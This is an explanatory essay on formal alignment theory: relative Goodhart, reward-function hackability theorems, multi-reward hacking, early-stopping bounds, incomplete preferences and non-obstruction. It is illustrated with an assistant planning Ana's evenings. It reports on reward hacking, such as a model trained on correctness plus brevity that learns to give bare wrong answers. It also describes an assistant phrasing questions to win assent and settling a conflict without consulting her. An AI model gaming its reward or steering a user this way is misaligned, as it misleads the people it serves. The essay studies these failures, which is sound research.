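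Meta-preferences also guide the choice between models at different scales. When Steiner says that he likes dancing, he is using a model that divides his day into activities such as dancing and taking the bus. When he says that he likes the taste of sugar, he is using a model of momentary sensations. A system that added up his sensations might conclude that he should stay at home eating sugar instead of ever going dancing. He thinks this would obviously be wrong, and one explanation is that he doesn't want others to model him only at the scale of sensations.

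A system would have to infer people's meta-preferences from what they say and do, as it does their other preferences, and meta-preferences can also conflict. Steiner accepts that this makes the account self-referential but considers that harmless.

He gives special weight to the meta-preference for keeping the world within the domain of validity of people's preferences. A physical theory might come with a stated limit, such as a warning not to use Newtonian mechanics above a tenth of the speed of light. For preferences, he proposes comparing many reasonable models and taking the domain to be the region where they broadly agree about what the person wants. This region has no sharp edge, since trust should fall gradually as disagreement grows. Situations where the models disagree about what someone wants are outside the domain, even if the models all predict that person's behaviour perfectly.

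### The four mechanisms without true values

Steiner restates Goodhart's law without relying on True Values. In Absolute Goodhart, optimising a proxy drives it away from the True Values. In Relative Goodhart, optimising one model of a person's values drives it away from other reasonable models, especially those that seem obvious to people when they reason in words. All four mechanisms of Goodhart's law also apply to this relative version.

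The arithmetic of regressional Goodhart also applies when comparing two models of what Ana values. Suppose that each model's score is the sum of a part they share and a part of its own, with all three parts independent and following the same bell curve centred on zero. A plan that scores 10 on one model then has an expected score of 5 on the other, whether or not the shared part is true. Steiner adds that models tend to agree close to the data used to fit them and to diverge further away, so a search for the highest score on any one model also tends to find plans on which the models disagree.

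Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation produces circumstances very different from those in which different models of a person's values agreed. For instance, a model based on what Ana says and one based on what she does may both favour a quiet evening once a week, but disagree widely about a life of nothing but quiet evenings.

In causal Goodhart, an intervention raises the score on one reading of a person's values without affecting whatever made another reading agree with it. Ana usually says yes to plans she would endorse on reflection, so what she says and what she would endorse are correlated. If an assistant learns to phrase its questions so that she says yes more often, the plan's score rises on the first reading but stays the same on the second. Steiner notes a related problem with models at different scales, where an intervention can change someone's moment-to-moment sensations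 without changing a description of their day.

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits its knowledge of which reading of a person's values the system optimises. If Ana's assistant infers her values from her past clicks, an advertiser can design events that attract clicks and so score well on that reading, regardless of how they score on the others.

The main advantage of Relative Goodhart over Absolute Goodhart is that designers have access to everything they need to compare. Absolute Goodhart requires the correlation between the proxy and V, the true utility function, which is unknown. Under Relative Goodhart, designers can calculate the correlation between two models of what a person values once they have built both, because neither model has to be true. They can therefore measure how much the models disagree, but this doesn't guarantee that either model is reasonable.

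### Failures that have no place in the usual definition

Steiner uses relative Goodhart to name three failures that are hard to express as a low score on V. One is that an AI system can model people in a way they would reject. For example, a system trained to predict when people press a "like" button may learn, once it understands the world well enough, to equate good outcomes with someone pressing the button. People who object to this object to how the system interprets them, and they may be unable to tell from a particular plan whether the system has interpreted them this way. Steiner compares them to a weak chess player who wants to win but can't evaluate a move suggested by Garry Kasparov.

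A system can also do a bad job of resolving conflicts within a person's values. If it broke every apparent tie between someone's moral intuitions by choosing the option that produced more paperclips, it might never make a clearly wrong choice, but the person would have good reason to reject the procedure. Finally, a system can change the world so that reasonable models of what people value disagree and it is no longer useful to talk about their preferences.

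A defender of V could account for the first two failures by making V depend on how the system reasons as well as on what happens. Steiner says the line is blurry, since a more detailed model could also treat the objection to a life of eating sugar as an ordinary preference. The third failure is harder to account for. If V assigns a number to every outcome, strange outcomes may be difficult to evaluate, but V itself never breaks down. Steiner thinks it does break down for some outcomes, and that a better theory would not reveal a wonderful world among them.

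### Armstrong on underdefined preferences

Steiner credits many of these ideas to Stuart Armstrong, who holds that human preferences are underdefined and uses the term model splintering for what happens to them when new concepts arise. People state goals such as saving lives or making money using features of their model of the world. *Value generalisation theory of change* explains that a goal may no longer be well defined once a model with different features replaces the old one. Someone who used to value honour, for example, may come to distinguish several things that the word covered, and the old goal doesn't settle which of them to pursue.

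Splintering comes in degrees. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Armstrong describes a continuum. At one end is the question of whether a car painted a new colour is still a car. At the other end are changes in the basic concepts people use to describe the world, where it may be unclear how to proceed.

Armstrong also distinguishes cases where people know what they want from cases where they don't. If a robot flips a toy block over instead of putting it on top of another, people know what they wanted, and the robot needs more feedback. As an example of the second kind, *Beyond the human training distribution* describes an AI chief executive that stops trying to raise the share price and finds another way to benefit shareholders, in a scenario that includes living teddies grown from human brain tissue. Armstrong writes that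 he could approve or disapprove of what it does, depending on the circumstances. Asking him more questions would not uncover a settled answer, so the system needs some acceptable way to resolve the ambiguity.

Armstrong studies the transition from an older model to a newer one, while Steiner compares different models of a person side by side. A reader showed why this difference matters with the example of a classifier trained only on pictures of black cats and white dogs. The classifier learns to sort by colour and is then shown a white cat. The situation is new, but the classifier still uses the same features, so nothing has splintered in the sense of moving to a new model. Steiner's definition covers the case because "sort by colour" and "sort by species" agreed on all the training pictures but disagree on this one. Armstrong doubted that the distinction mattered much, since remedies for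 one problem might well work for the other.

Their aims also differ. Steiner says he is less interested than Armstrong in building imperfect models of people with existing tools, and more interested in new methods that could learn the whole structure. According to the alignment researcher Steve Byrnes, Armstrong thinks the end result has to be a utility function, because only an agent that maximises one would have no reason to revise its values. On that view, people might reasonably construct a utility function even if they didn't have one to begin with.

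### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes, who works on the mechanisms of human motivation, suggested that Steiner could drop the word "model" and say that people have many preferences that sometimes conflict, especially in unfamiliar situations. In the trolley problem, where someone can save several people by killing one, a dislike of killing conflicts with a wish to save lives. Byrnes finds this more natural than saying that two models of one person give different answers.

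Steiner accepted the rewording but didn't want to treat each model as a separate agent inside the person. A thermostat can also be described in several ways, but those descriptions aren't separate agents bargaining with one another. He also expected far more models than the couple of dozen inner agents people usually imagine, perhaps ten thousand, most of them overlapping. Byrnes replied that Steiner was asking how an AI system would model people, while he himself was asking how human motivation works.

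Byrnes's description is simpler for the trolley problem, where both preferences are obvious. It is less helpful for Ana and her phone. Saying that a wish to sleep conflicts with a wish to scroll requires first deciding that the scrolling expresses a wish and isn't merely a lapse. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that her behaviour doesn't determine which it is, and Steiner holds that even the exact state of her brain might be compatible with different answers.

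Another objection concerns the advice to stay within the domain of validity. Byrnes had suggested that people trust their own future preferences in strange situations because they have no alternative. Steiner said that he would not trust his own, least of all in situations chosen for their strangeness, and that he would want an AI system to look at such situations and then avoid them. Byrnes agreed about deliberately chosen situations but said that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past and people want advanced AI systems to invent new technologies.

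Steiner's definition partly answers this, because the domain depends on agreement between readings rather than familiarity. A cure for a disease would be new, but every reasonable reading of a patient's values may favour it. Some changes would still divide the readings however carefully a system proceeded, and doing nothing can also lead to a future that divides them. Steiner concedes that refusing to leave familiar territory could have serious drawbacks. A reader of *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, his later defence of these posts, proposed treating human values as a subject for cautious experimental science, in which researchers don't trust a model beyond the range that experiments support. This is more promising than staying with the familiar because experiments can extend that range, but it is too slow when people must choose immediately between unfamiliar options.

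### What a formal theory still needs

The definition of an agent-shaped model is the most serious gap. If the set of admissible models is too broad, it includes one in which people want whatever they do (the first row of the table above), and even one in which they want to obey the laws of physics. If it also includes the anti-rational model, the domain of validity disappears, because R and −R rank every pair of outcomes in opposite order, except for ties. Relative Goodhart therefore can't produce any verdict until someone excludes the absurd models.

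Familiar ways of narrowing the set of models also have problems. Some methods assume that people maximise a utility function but make random mistakes, with worse mistakes exponentially less likely. Real mistakes, however, are often systematic. The model must also limit which actions count as available. Steiner observes that he doesn't perform the physically possible movements that would cure cancer, and that it would be silly to conclude that he is in favour of cancer. For now he relies on common sense about what people can do. He expects any definition to remain somewhat arbitrary, just as the choice of programming language is when measuring complexity.

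Comparing preferences across models with different concepts is also an open problem. A model of Steiner's day contains bus journeys and computer games, while a model of his sensations contains the feel of sandpaper. A system must translate between the two models before it can find conflicts between their preferences. Even recognising the simple conflict between bacon and staying slim requires such a translation. Armstrong has tried to formalise moves between models with category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the mappings between them. In slides for a talk, he lists weaknesses in this attempt, including that the features are not well integrated into the formalism and that transitions between models are not so easy to understand.

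### The shared case judged by comparing readings

In the case of Ana's assistant, suppose that all three readings come from admissible models and that someone has solved the translation problem. Plan C scores below the baseline of 5 on all three readings, so it counts as a failure without anyone having to declare one of them true. Because C is bad on every reading, it lies within the domain of validity and violates a one-sided preference.

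The models differ most clearly on Plan D, which is the best plan judged by what Ana endorses on reflection but worse than doing nothing judged by what she says or does. Steiner's conservatism counts against Plan D. Plan A is the safe choice because it improves on the baseline under every model.

The readings also give conflicting results for plan B, which scores above the baseline on what Ana says and endorses but below it on what she does. Across the evenings the earlier assistant planned, what she says has a correlation of 0.87 with what she endorses and −0.65 with what she does. These correlations show that the conflict lies in her habits, but not whether those habits should count.

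That depends on Ana's meta-preferences. If she wants the assistant to ignore her habits, plan B is better than the baseline on both remaining readings and is therefore acceptable, though those readings still conflict over D. If she thinks her habits reveal something she is reluctant to admit, B remains contested. The assistant picks B whenever C is unavailable, without asking her how she regards her habits, so its way of settling the conflict is faulty even if B turns out to be acceptable to her.

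## Hackability as a relation between two reward functions

Steiner's relative Goodhart concerns readings of a person that agree at first and diverge under optimisation, but he gave no exact test for whether two readings conflict. Skalse, Howe and colleagues supplied one in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), although they had a true reward function in mind. They wanted to know when optimising a proxy could make behaviour worse by the true standard. Because nobody can reliably predict which policies a training run will pass through, they asked whether any change of policy could raise the proxy return while lowering the true return.

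### The definition

Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under two reward functions R₁ and R₂. The two functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are unhackable if they don't rank any two policies in opposite orders. They can still be unhackable if one function ranks two policies as equal and the other ranks one of them higher.

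The relation is symmetric, because swapping R₁ and R₂ leaves the condition unchanged. Skalse and colleagues interpret one function as the true reward and the other as the proxy, but the definition depends only on how each function orders policies. It therefore also applies to two interpretations of what a person wants, neither of which is the true one.

They regard the symmetry as the main weakness of their definition. A policy with low proxy return and high true return can make a pair of reward functions hackable, even though training on the proxy is unlikely to find that policy. In their example, a system learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. But the symmetry is an advantage for someone who doubts that V exists.

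### A cleaning robot

The paper's main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A deterministic policy involves no randomness, so here it is a choice of which rooms to clean. The true reward, [1, 1, 1], gives one point for each clean room, with the rooms listed in the order above. One proxy, [1, 1, 0], omits the kitchen, and another, [1, 0, 0], omits the bedroom too.

| Rooms cleaned | True reward [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
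|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable with the true reward because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, 1 to 0, while the true reward scores them 1 to 2. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable as long as the robot's policies are deterministic. If one set of rooms scores higher than another on this proxy, it includes at least one more of the attic and the bedroom, so its true reward is at least as high even if it leaves out the kitchen.

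A proxy can also go wrong by ignoring differences in importance. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable with respect to the true reward. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5.

Skalse and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that a proxy can leave out details if together they matter less than any one detail that remains, but this is only a rough guide. Suppose the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 0.8, and the proxy omits only the kitchen. The kitchen matters less than either other room, but the proxy ranks the bedroom alone (1.5) above the attic and kitchen together, which it values at 1 although they are worth 1.8. To be sure that a proxy is unhackable, one has to check that it doesn't reverse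 the order of any two sets of rooms.

### Simplification

Designers often hope that a proxy is a simpler version of what they want. Skalse and colleagues define simplification as a special case of unhackability that, unlike unhackability itself, has a direction. R₂ is a simplification of R₁ if, for all policies π and π′ in the set,

- J₁(π) < J₁(π′) implies J₂(π) ≤ J₂(π′), and
- J₁(π) = J₁(π′) implies J₂(π) = J₂(π′),

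and R₂ ranks at least one pair of policies as equal that R₁ does not. A simplification can turn a strict ranking into a tie, but it can't reverse a ranking or break a tie.

In the robot example, [1, 1, 1] is a simplification of [1, 1.5, 2] because it depends only on how many rooms the robot cleans. But [1, 1, 0] is not a simplification of [1, 1, 1], even though the two are unhackable, because the true reward is the same for the attic and the kitchen and the proxy reward isn't.

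Removing one distinction can force the removal of others. Suppose the owner decides that the attic doesn't matter once the other two rooms are clean. If the reward is the sum of the points for each clean room, the attic must then be worth 0 points, so it doesn't matter when the other rooms are dirty either.

### The theorem

The proxy [1, 1, 0] becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, nine nights in ten, earns an average of 0.9 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every night, earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Always cleaning the attic would tie with always cleaning the kitchen on the true reward, but a small chance of skipping the attic makes that option worse than the kitchen on the true reward while it remains better on the proxy.

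Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment and on any set of policies that contains an open set, an unhackable pair of reward functions must be equivalent unless at least one of them is constant. Two reward functions are equivalent on a set of policies if they rank those policies in the same order, and a reward function is constant on the set if it gives all of them the same return. A set of policies is open if, for each policy in it, the set also includes every policy with slightly different odds of each action.

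The set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random) contains an open set. The paper's abstract mentions only the exception for constant reward functions, but equivalent functions are also an exception. For example, doubling every reward in a non-constant function gives another non-constant function that can't be hackable with the original.

The theorem still applies when we consider only the policies whose proxy return is within some fixed distance of the best, however small that distance. It also applies when we consider only nearly deterministic policies.

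The proof depends on the fact that return is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action. Let F(s, a) be the average number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, usually with later times counting for less. Then

J(π) = Σ F(s, a) · r(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. One can therefore treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Policies with the same return under a given reward function lie on a flat surface, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three.

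For a policy inside the open set, each reward function defines a surface through the policy's point, made up of points with equal value under that function. If the two surfaces cross, there is a wedge of points that are better than the original policy under R₁ and worse under R₂. Skalse and colleagues show that the visit counts of an open set of policies leave no gaps around the point, so some points in the wedge belong to actual policies. Any of these policies, together with the original one, makes the two functions hackable. Unhackable functions must therefore have the same surfaces, which means their orderings are either identical or exactly opposite. Opposite orderings are hackable, so the orderings must be identical. Linearity extends the result from this neighbourhood to the rest of the set.

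*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem differently, by comparing the gradients of J₁ and J₂. If the gradients point in different directions at any policy where neither is zero, some small change to that policy raises one return and lowers the other.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that a designer can't rely on a reward for a narrow task alone, because a proxy that rewards only a task such as cleaning is hackable when the true reward is people's broad values. They also consider learned reward models almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them to train a policy in a safe setting, then checking that policy before deployment. But they call their definition arguably too strict, and stress that hackability is far from a guarantee that hacking will occur.

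### Finite sets of policies

With finitely many policies, there are usually unhackable pairs of reward functions that are neither constant nor equivalent. One can be found by gradually changing R₁ into −R₁, which reverses every ranking. The ordering first changes when some policies become tied, before any have swapped places. The function at that point is unhackable with R₁ but not equivalent to it.

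The original theorem required only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this by also requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. With just two policies, for instance, a second reward function is equivalent if it ranks them in the same order, hackable if it ranks them in the opposite order, and constant if it ranks them as equal. If there are enough policies to avoid this problem and they all have different returns under R₁, then R₁ also has a simplification that isn't constant.

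A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so this result covers them. It is less reassuring about language models, which usually sample their words from a distribution that training adjusts in small steps.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues choose a set of only two policies, the proxy's best policy and a reference policy. Unhackability then requires only that the proxy and the true reward don't rank these two policies in opposite orders. This is much easier to prove, but it gives no guarantee about the intermediate policies that training passes through.

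### A consequence for several criteria

Skalse and colleagues compare one proxy with one true reward, but their theorem also has a consequence, which they do not draw, for people with several criteria. If two criteria are non-constant reward functions that order the set of all stochastic policies differently, then any non-constant proxy is hackable with respect to at least one of them.

To see why, suppose the proxy were unhackable with both criteria. By the theorem, it would be equivalent to each of them, so the two criteria would order the policies in the same way, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument applies to k criteria. If no two of them give the same ordering, the proxy can be equivalent to at most one, so it is hackable with at least k − 1.

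A weighted average of two criteria is itself a proxy, and unless it is constant, it is hackable with respect to at least one of them. A designer who wants a proxy that is unhackable with respect to every criterion must either choose a constant one, which gives the system nothing to optimise, or restrict the set of allowed policies.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, show how combining criteria can go wrong in practice. They trained language models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for brevity. When they added the two rewards, a small model learned to give a bare, wrong answer. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, it replied "1", but the correct answer is 4. A larger model, allowed four attempts per problem, had a success rate of 0.220 when trained with the sum and 0.581 when it received credit for brevity only if its answer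 was also correct.

Their definition of multi-reward hacking is narrower than hackability. The combined reward exhibits multi-reward hacking if, for every policy that is best under the combined reward, some other policy has a lower combined return and a higher true return. This definition focuses on the policies that strong optimisation would find, but it requires a true reward, R*.

A simplified version of their mathematical model shows that whether a behaviour counts as hacking depends on R*. Suppose that a model can give either a short answer that is always wrong or a long answer that is right 60 per cent of the time. If training gives a reward of 1 for correctness and 1 for brevity, the short answer earns 1 and the long answer earns 0.6 on average, so training favours the short answer. If R* gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, the long answer is better, at 0.54 against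 0.1, and giving the short one is hacking. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the short answer is better, at 0.4 against 0.36, and giving it is what people want.

### The shared case

For Ana's assistant, the proxy is hackable with every reading, because it ranks plan C above plan A while all three readings rank A above C. The readings are also hackable with one another. The reading based on what Ana says ranks plan B above plan A, and the one based on what she does reverses that order. Both rank plan A above plan D, while the reading based on what she endorses on reflection ranks D far above A.

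Replacing the proxy can't remove all the conflicts. Even if the assistant optimised exactly what Ana endorses, its goal would be hackable with what she says and with what she does. If hackability with some reading were enough to make an assistant misaligned, every assistant with a non-constant goal would be misaligned.

There is an exception if the assistant must choose one option with certainty. A proxy can then rank plan C below the other options and still be unhackable with all three readings, because no reading ranks C above any of them. It must rank the baseline and plans A, B and D as equal, because the readings conflict about A and B, A and D, and the baseline and D. Apart from complete indifference, this is the only ordering that is safe with all three readings.

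Even this proxy becomes hackable once the assistant can choose at random. Suppose it gives 0 points to C and 1 to everything else. Always picking D then scores higher on the proxy than picking B nine times in ten and C otherwise (1 versus 0.9), but lower on what Ana says (4 versus 8.3).

Hackability thus means that two reward functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. It doesn't show which reward function is at fault, and both policies may be good. The robot that cleans only the attic has a hackable proxy, but the house is still cleaner than it would be without the robot, so the robot is beneficial relative to the baseline value of Marklund and colleagues. Their measure supports that conclusion because it includes a true reward.

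### Measuring the disagreement and limiting optimisation

Laidlaw and colleagues found unhackability "clearly too restrictive" and replaced it with their definition based on correlation and a reference policy. Skalse and colleagues themselves suggested ignoring reversals in which the true returns differ by less than some amount ε, which requires someone to name the true reward. Their alternative was to weight each reversal by how likely training is to encounter it.

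*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a symmetric version of the first idea, but for errors in a system's predictions rather than in its goals. Two predictive models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies oppositely and the difference in return exceeds ε under each model. Both models use the same reward function, so the differences are in the same units. Applying the idea to two readings of a person would require putting them on a common scale.

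Karwowski and colleagues measure how much two reward functions disagree without putting them on a common scale. They treat each function as an arrow in the space of visit counts, remove any part that doesn't affect the ordering of policies, and take the angle between the two arrows. The angle is 0° when the functions are equivalent and 180° when they are exactly opposed. It doesn't depend on which function comes first, and multiplying all the rewards in one function by a positive number doesn't change it.

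They also tested how often optimisation does harm. They generated many small environments, such as grids and trees, drew random pairs of reward functions, and built a series of proxies between the two in each pair. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true return was lower under full optimisation than at some earlier point. The theorem implies that nearly all of these proxies formed a hackable pair with the true reward, so hackability is a poor guide to whether optimisation will do harm.

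The geometry helps explain the difference. If the angle between the proxy and true reward functions is less than 90°, moving straight in the direction of the proxy also raises the true return. Eventually the policy reaches the boundary of what is possible in the environment and has to move along it. The true return may then keep rising or start to fall, and a fall is more likely when the angle is larger.

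Karwowski and colleagues use this to decide when to stop. Suppose that a designer knows that the true reward is within some angle θ of the proxy. They prove that a step is safe for every reward function within that angle as long as

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in visit counts) ≥ sin θ × (length of the proxy's arrow).

Stopping at the first step that fails this test prevented the fall in every experiment, but it lost an average of between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee holds for every reward function within θ of the proxy, so nobody has to decide which one is true. A designer with several interpretations of what a person wants could set θ to the largest angle between the proxy and any of them, as long as that angle is below 90°.

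For Ana's assistant, which makes a single choice among five options, the angle depends only on the correlation between two columns of the table, with all five options counted equally.

| Functions compared | Angle |
|---|---|
| Proxy and what Ana says | 104° |
| Proxy and what Ana does | 148° |
| Proxy and what Ana endorses | 98° |
| What Ana says and what she does | 79° |
| What Ana says and what she endorses | 95° |
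| What Ana does and what she endorses | 88° |

The proxy is more than 90° from every reading, so early stopping can't help. If the assistant starts out equally likely to choose each of the five options, its first small step towards a higher proxy score lowers its average score on each of the three readings. This didn't show for two of the readings in the earlier assistant's evenings, because it never carried out plans C or D.

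The angle between two of the readings, what Ana says and what she endorses, is almost as large as the angle between the proxy and what she endorses. The angle alone would therefore give nearly as much reason to call one of these readings a bad proxy for the other. But only the proxy favours plan C, which every reading ranks below doing nothing.

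## Judging by several criteria and by what they agree on

Ana's three readings agree about plan C, which suggests a definition of failure. A person's values may consist of several criteria, with no fact about how much each one counts. In that case, a system has clearly gone wrong if its result is worse than the baseline by at least one criterion and better by none. This definition doesn't use V. Its appeal depends on whether people's preferences are incomplete. The best-known argument for incompleteness is about small improvements.

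### The small-improvement argument

The choice between an orchestra and a hospital illustrates this argument, because an extra ten euros a month did not decide it. In a similar example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and slightly improving the legal career doesn't make it the better of the two.

Ruth Chang, who named the argument, gave it a general form. Let A+ be a slightly improved version of A.

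1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is not better than B, worse than B or equally good.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces a version of the argument, framed in terms of preferences, to the 1950s, when R. Duncan Luce published one that he credited to Howard Raiffa. The conclusion follows from the premises, given that anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other, so critics dispute the premises.

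Some critics think that one career is better and that the person can't tell which. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), the philosopher Kangyu Wang answers with Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him, he would still find the choice hard, so missing facts are not the whole difficulty. But he might still not know how much each consideration matters, so the reply weakens the objection without refuting it.

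Other critics appeal to vagueness. It may be neither true nor false that the better-paid legal career is better than the musical one, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. *The small improvement argument* (2008) and Gustafsson (2013) both claim that the argument can't rule this out. They may be right, but this makes little difference to a definition of misalignment. On one common account of vagueness, a vague word has many acceptable precise meanings, and a statement is definitely true if it is true on all of them. If "better" is vague in this way, each precise meaning gives a complete ordering, and one outcome is definitely better than another only when all these orderings rank it higher.

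Chang herself thinks the two careers may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She compares Mozart with Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative. She then imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect can't make two such different artists incomparable if they were comparable before, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. If so, there may be a rational way to choose between options that are on a par. But parity isn't equality, so a single utility function still can't represent it.

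### A set of utility functions

Incomplete preferences can still be orderly. Robert Aumann began studying in 1962 what remains of expected utility theory without the assumption of completeness, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved the result that people now use. It concerns lotteries, which assign a probability to each outcome. Suppose that a person's relation "at least as good as" meets four conditions:

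- Every lottery is at least as good as itself (reflexivity).
- If p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then p is at least as good as r (transitivity).
- Mixing p and q with the same third lottery in the same proportion doesn't change how they compare (independence).
- If a comparison holds for a series of lotteries that get closer and closer to some limit, it also holds at the limit (continuity).

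Then there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any lotteries p and q,

p is at least as good as q ⇔ Σ p(x)·u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)·u(x) for every u in U,

where the sums run over all outcomes x. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an average. If the preferences are also complete, one function is enough and the result is ordinary expected utility. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, shows that a similar result holds without lotteries. When there are finitely many options, one option is at least as good as another exactly when every utility function that respects the person's preferences agrees.

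Dubra and colleagues also show that the preferences fix the set of functions in a precise sense, but not how many functions it contains. Adding the average of two functions in the set changes nothing, because the average agrees with any comparison on which both of them agree. A majority vote among the functions therefore has no clear meaning. If two functions out of three favour an option, adding averages could change the majority without changing the preferences that the set represents.

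The theorem shows that preferences can still have a lot of useful structure without being complete. It doesn't apply to someone whose preferences violate the four conditions, and it doesn't show that people have several utility functions in their heads.

### Better, worse or contested

Compared with a baseline, an outcome is

- unambiguously better if it dominates the baseline,
- unambiguously worse if the baseline dominates it, and
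- contested if it is better by some criterion and worse by another.

The only other possibility is a tie on every criterion. Ana's three readings, used as the criteria, give these verdicts:

| Plan | Better than the baseline by | Worse than the baseline by | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All three readings | None | Unambiguously better |
| B | What Ana says, what she endorses | What she does | Contested |
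| C | None | All three readings | Unambiguously worse |
| D | What she endorses | What Ana says, what she does | Contested |

Plan D would still be contested if its score of 25 were 6 or 6,000.

The sizes of differences within a reading do matter once chance is involved. Suppose the assistant carries out plan A with probability three-quarters and plan B otherwise. This lottery scores 7.5 on what Ana says, 5.25 on what she does and 6 on what she endorses. It is unambiguously better than the baseline, even though plan B is contested. If the probability of plan B rises above one-third, the score on what she does falls below the baseline's 5 and the lottery becomes contested too.

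An assistant that did nothing would never make Ana's evening worse than the baseline, but it would pass up plan A, which is better on every reading. A fuller definition therefore adds a second test, which the assistant fails if it chooses an option that another available option dominates. Plan C fails both tests. Plan B passes both, so an assistant that picks it has not clearly gone wrong. Steiner's approach is more demanding because it also requires the assistant to resolve the conflict between the readings in a way that Ana would accept.

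### Choices that no framing reverses

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a similar test that uses only a person's choices, with no model of what the person values. In their approach, a framing is any feature of a situation that may affect a choice without bearing on how good the options are, such as the order of a menu. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never, under any framing, picks the second when the first is available.

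Suppose Ana always picks plan A over an ordinary evening, which is the baseline. She picks plan B over the baseline when the assistant asks at lunchtime, but not when it asks late at night. Plan A is then better than the baseline, while plan B and the baseline are unranked.

This relation can't contain a cycle. If x were better than y, y better than z and z better than x, Ana could never pick anything from a menu of all three, because each would be worse than one of the others. But the relation need not be transitive. She might pick x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and x from {x, y, z}, but z from {x, z}. Then x is better than y and y is better than z, but x and z are unranked. Agreement among utility functions is always transitive, so a set of functions can't represent these verdicts.

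Working from choices alone makes the test easier to apply, but it can't expose a mistake that a person makes under every framing. If Ana looks at her phone until midnight no matter how the alternatives are presented, the phone counts as unambiguously better for her than sleep. Bernheim and Rangel allow observers to discard choices people make when they misunderstand their options. Discarding choices can only add rankings, so the verdicts depend on which choices the observer considers mistaken. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour alone can't determine which choices are mistaken.

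### Leaving people free to pursue different goals

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a condition called non-obstruction that also compares an AI system with a baseline by many criteria. His criteria are goals that a person might have. For each goal P in a set S, he considers how well the person could achieve P by acting on it, first with the AI system switched on and then with it switched off. The system is non-obstructive with respect to S if

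V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every P in S,

where V_P is the value, by goal P, that the person can expect to attain.

In one of Turner's examples, a person without the AI system can get either doughnuts or dogs. With the system, the person gets pancakes whatever they do. That is fine for someone who likes pancakes best, but it obstructs anyone who would rather have a dog. A system that leaves the person in control can be non-obstructive for many goals without knowing which one the person has. Turner uses this to explain why people want AI systems to accept correction. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) later analysed non-obstruction alongside a related property, shutdown instructability, which they prove is enough to preserve human autonomy and avoid harm to users.

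Non-obstruction can be stricter than a comparison of outcomes. Plan A scores 6 on what Ana endorses, and an ordinary evening scores 5. But suppose she could reach 10 on her own by pursuing what she endorses. An assistant that imposes plan A then obstructs that goal, even though plan A is unambiguously better than the baseline. The assistant would not obstruct it by only suggesting plan A and letting her refuse.

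Turner assumes for simplicity that the person has a true goal but doesn't know what it is, though his inequality works equally well without one. It requires predicting how the person would act under each goal in the set, including goals they have never had, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

### Impossibility theorems in population ethics

So far the case for incomplete orderings has rested on intuitions about single choices. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) argues for them from population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes and levels of welfare. Philosophers have proved that no complete ordering of populations can satisfy certain sets of plausible conditions. The simplest theorem that Eckersley discusses, by Gustaf Arrhenius, has four conditions, and an example with four populations shows how they conflict.

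| Population | Number of people | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | One million | 100 |
| P2 | One million, plus a much larger group | 101 for the million, 1 for the others |
| P3 | As many as in P2 | 2 |
| P4 | As many as in P2 | 3 |

- P2 is at least as good as P1, because raising everyone's welfare and adding lives worth living doesn't make a population worse.
- P3 is at least as good as P2 if the added group is large enough, because equality at a level between the two groups then makes up for what the better-off lose.
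- P4 is better than P3, because everyone in an equal population of the same size has higher welfare.
- P1 is at least as good as P4, on the assumption that a million excellent lives are at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living.

Together these make P4 better than itself.

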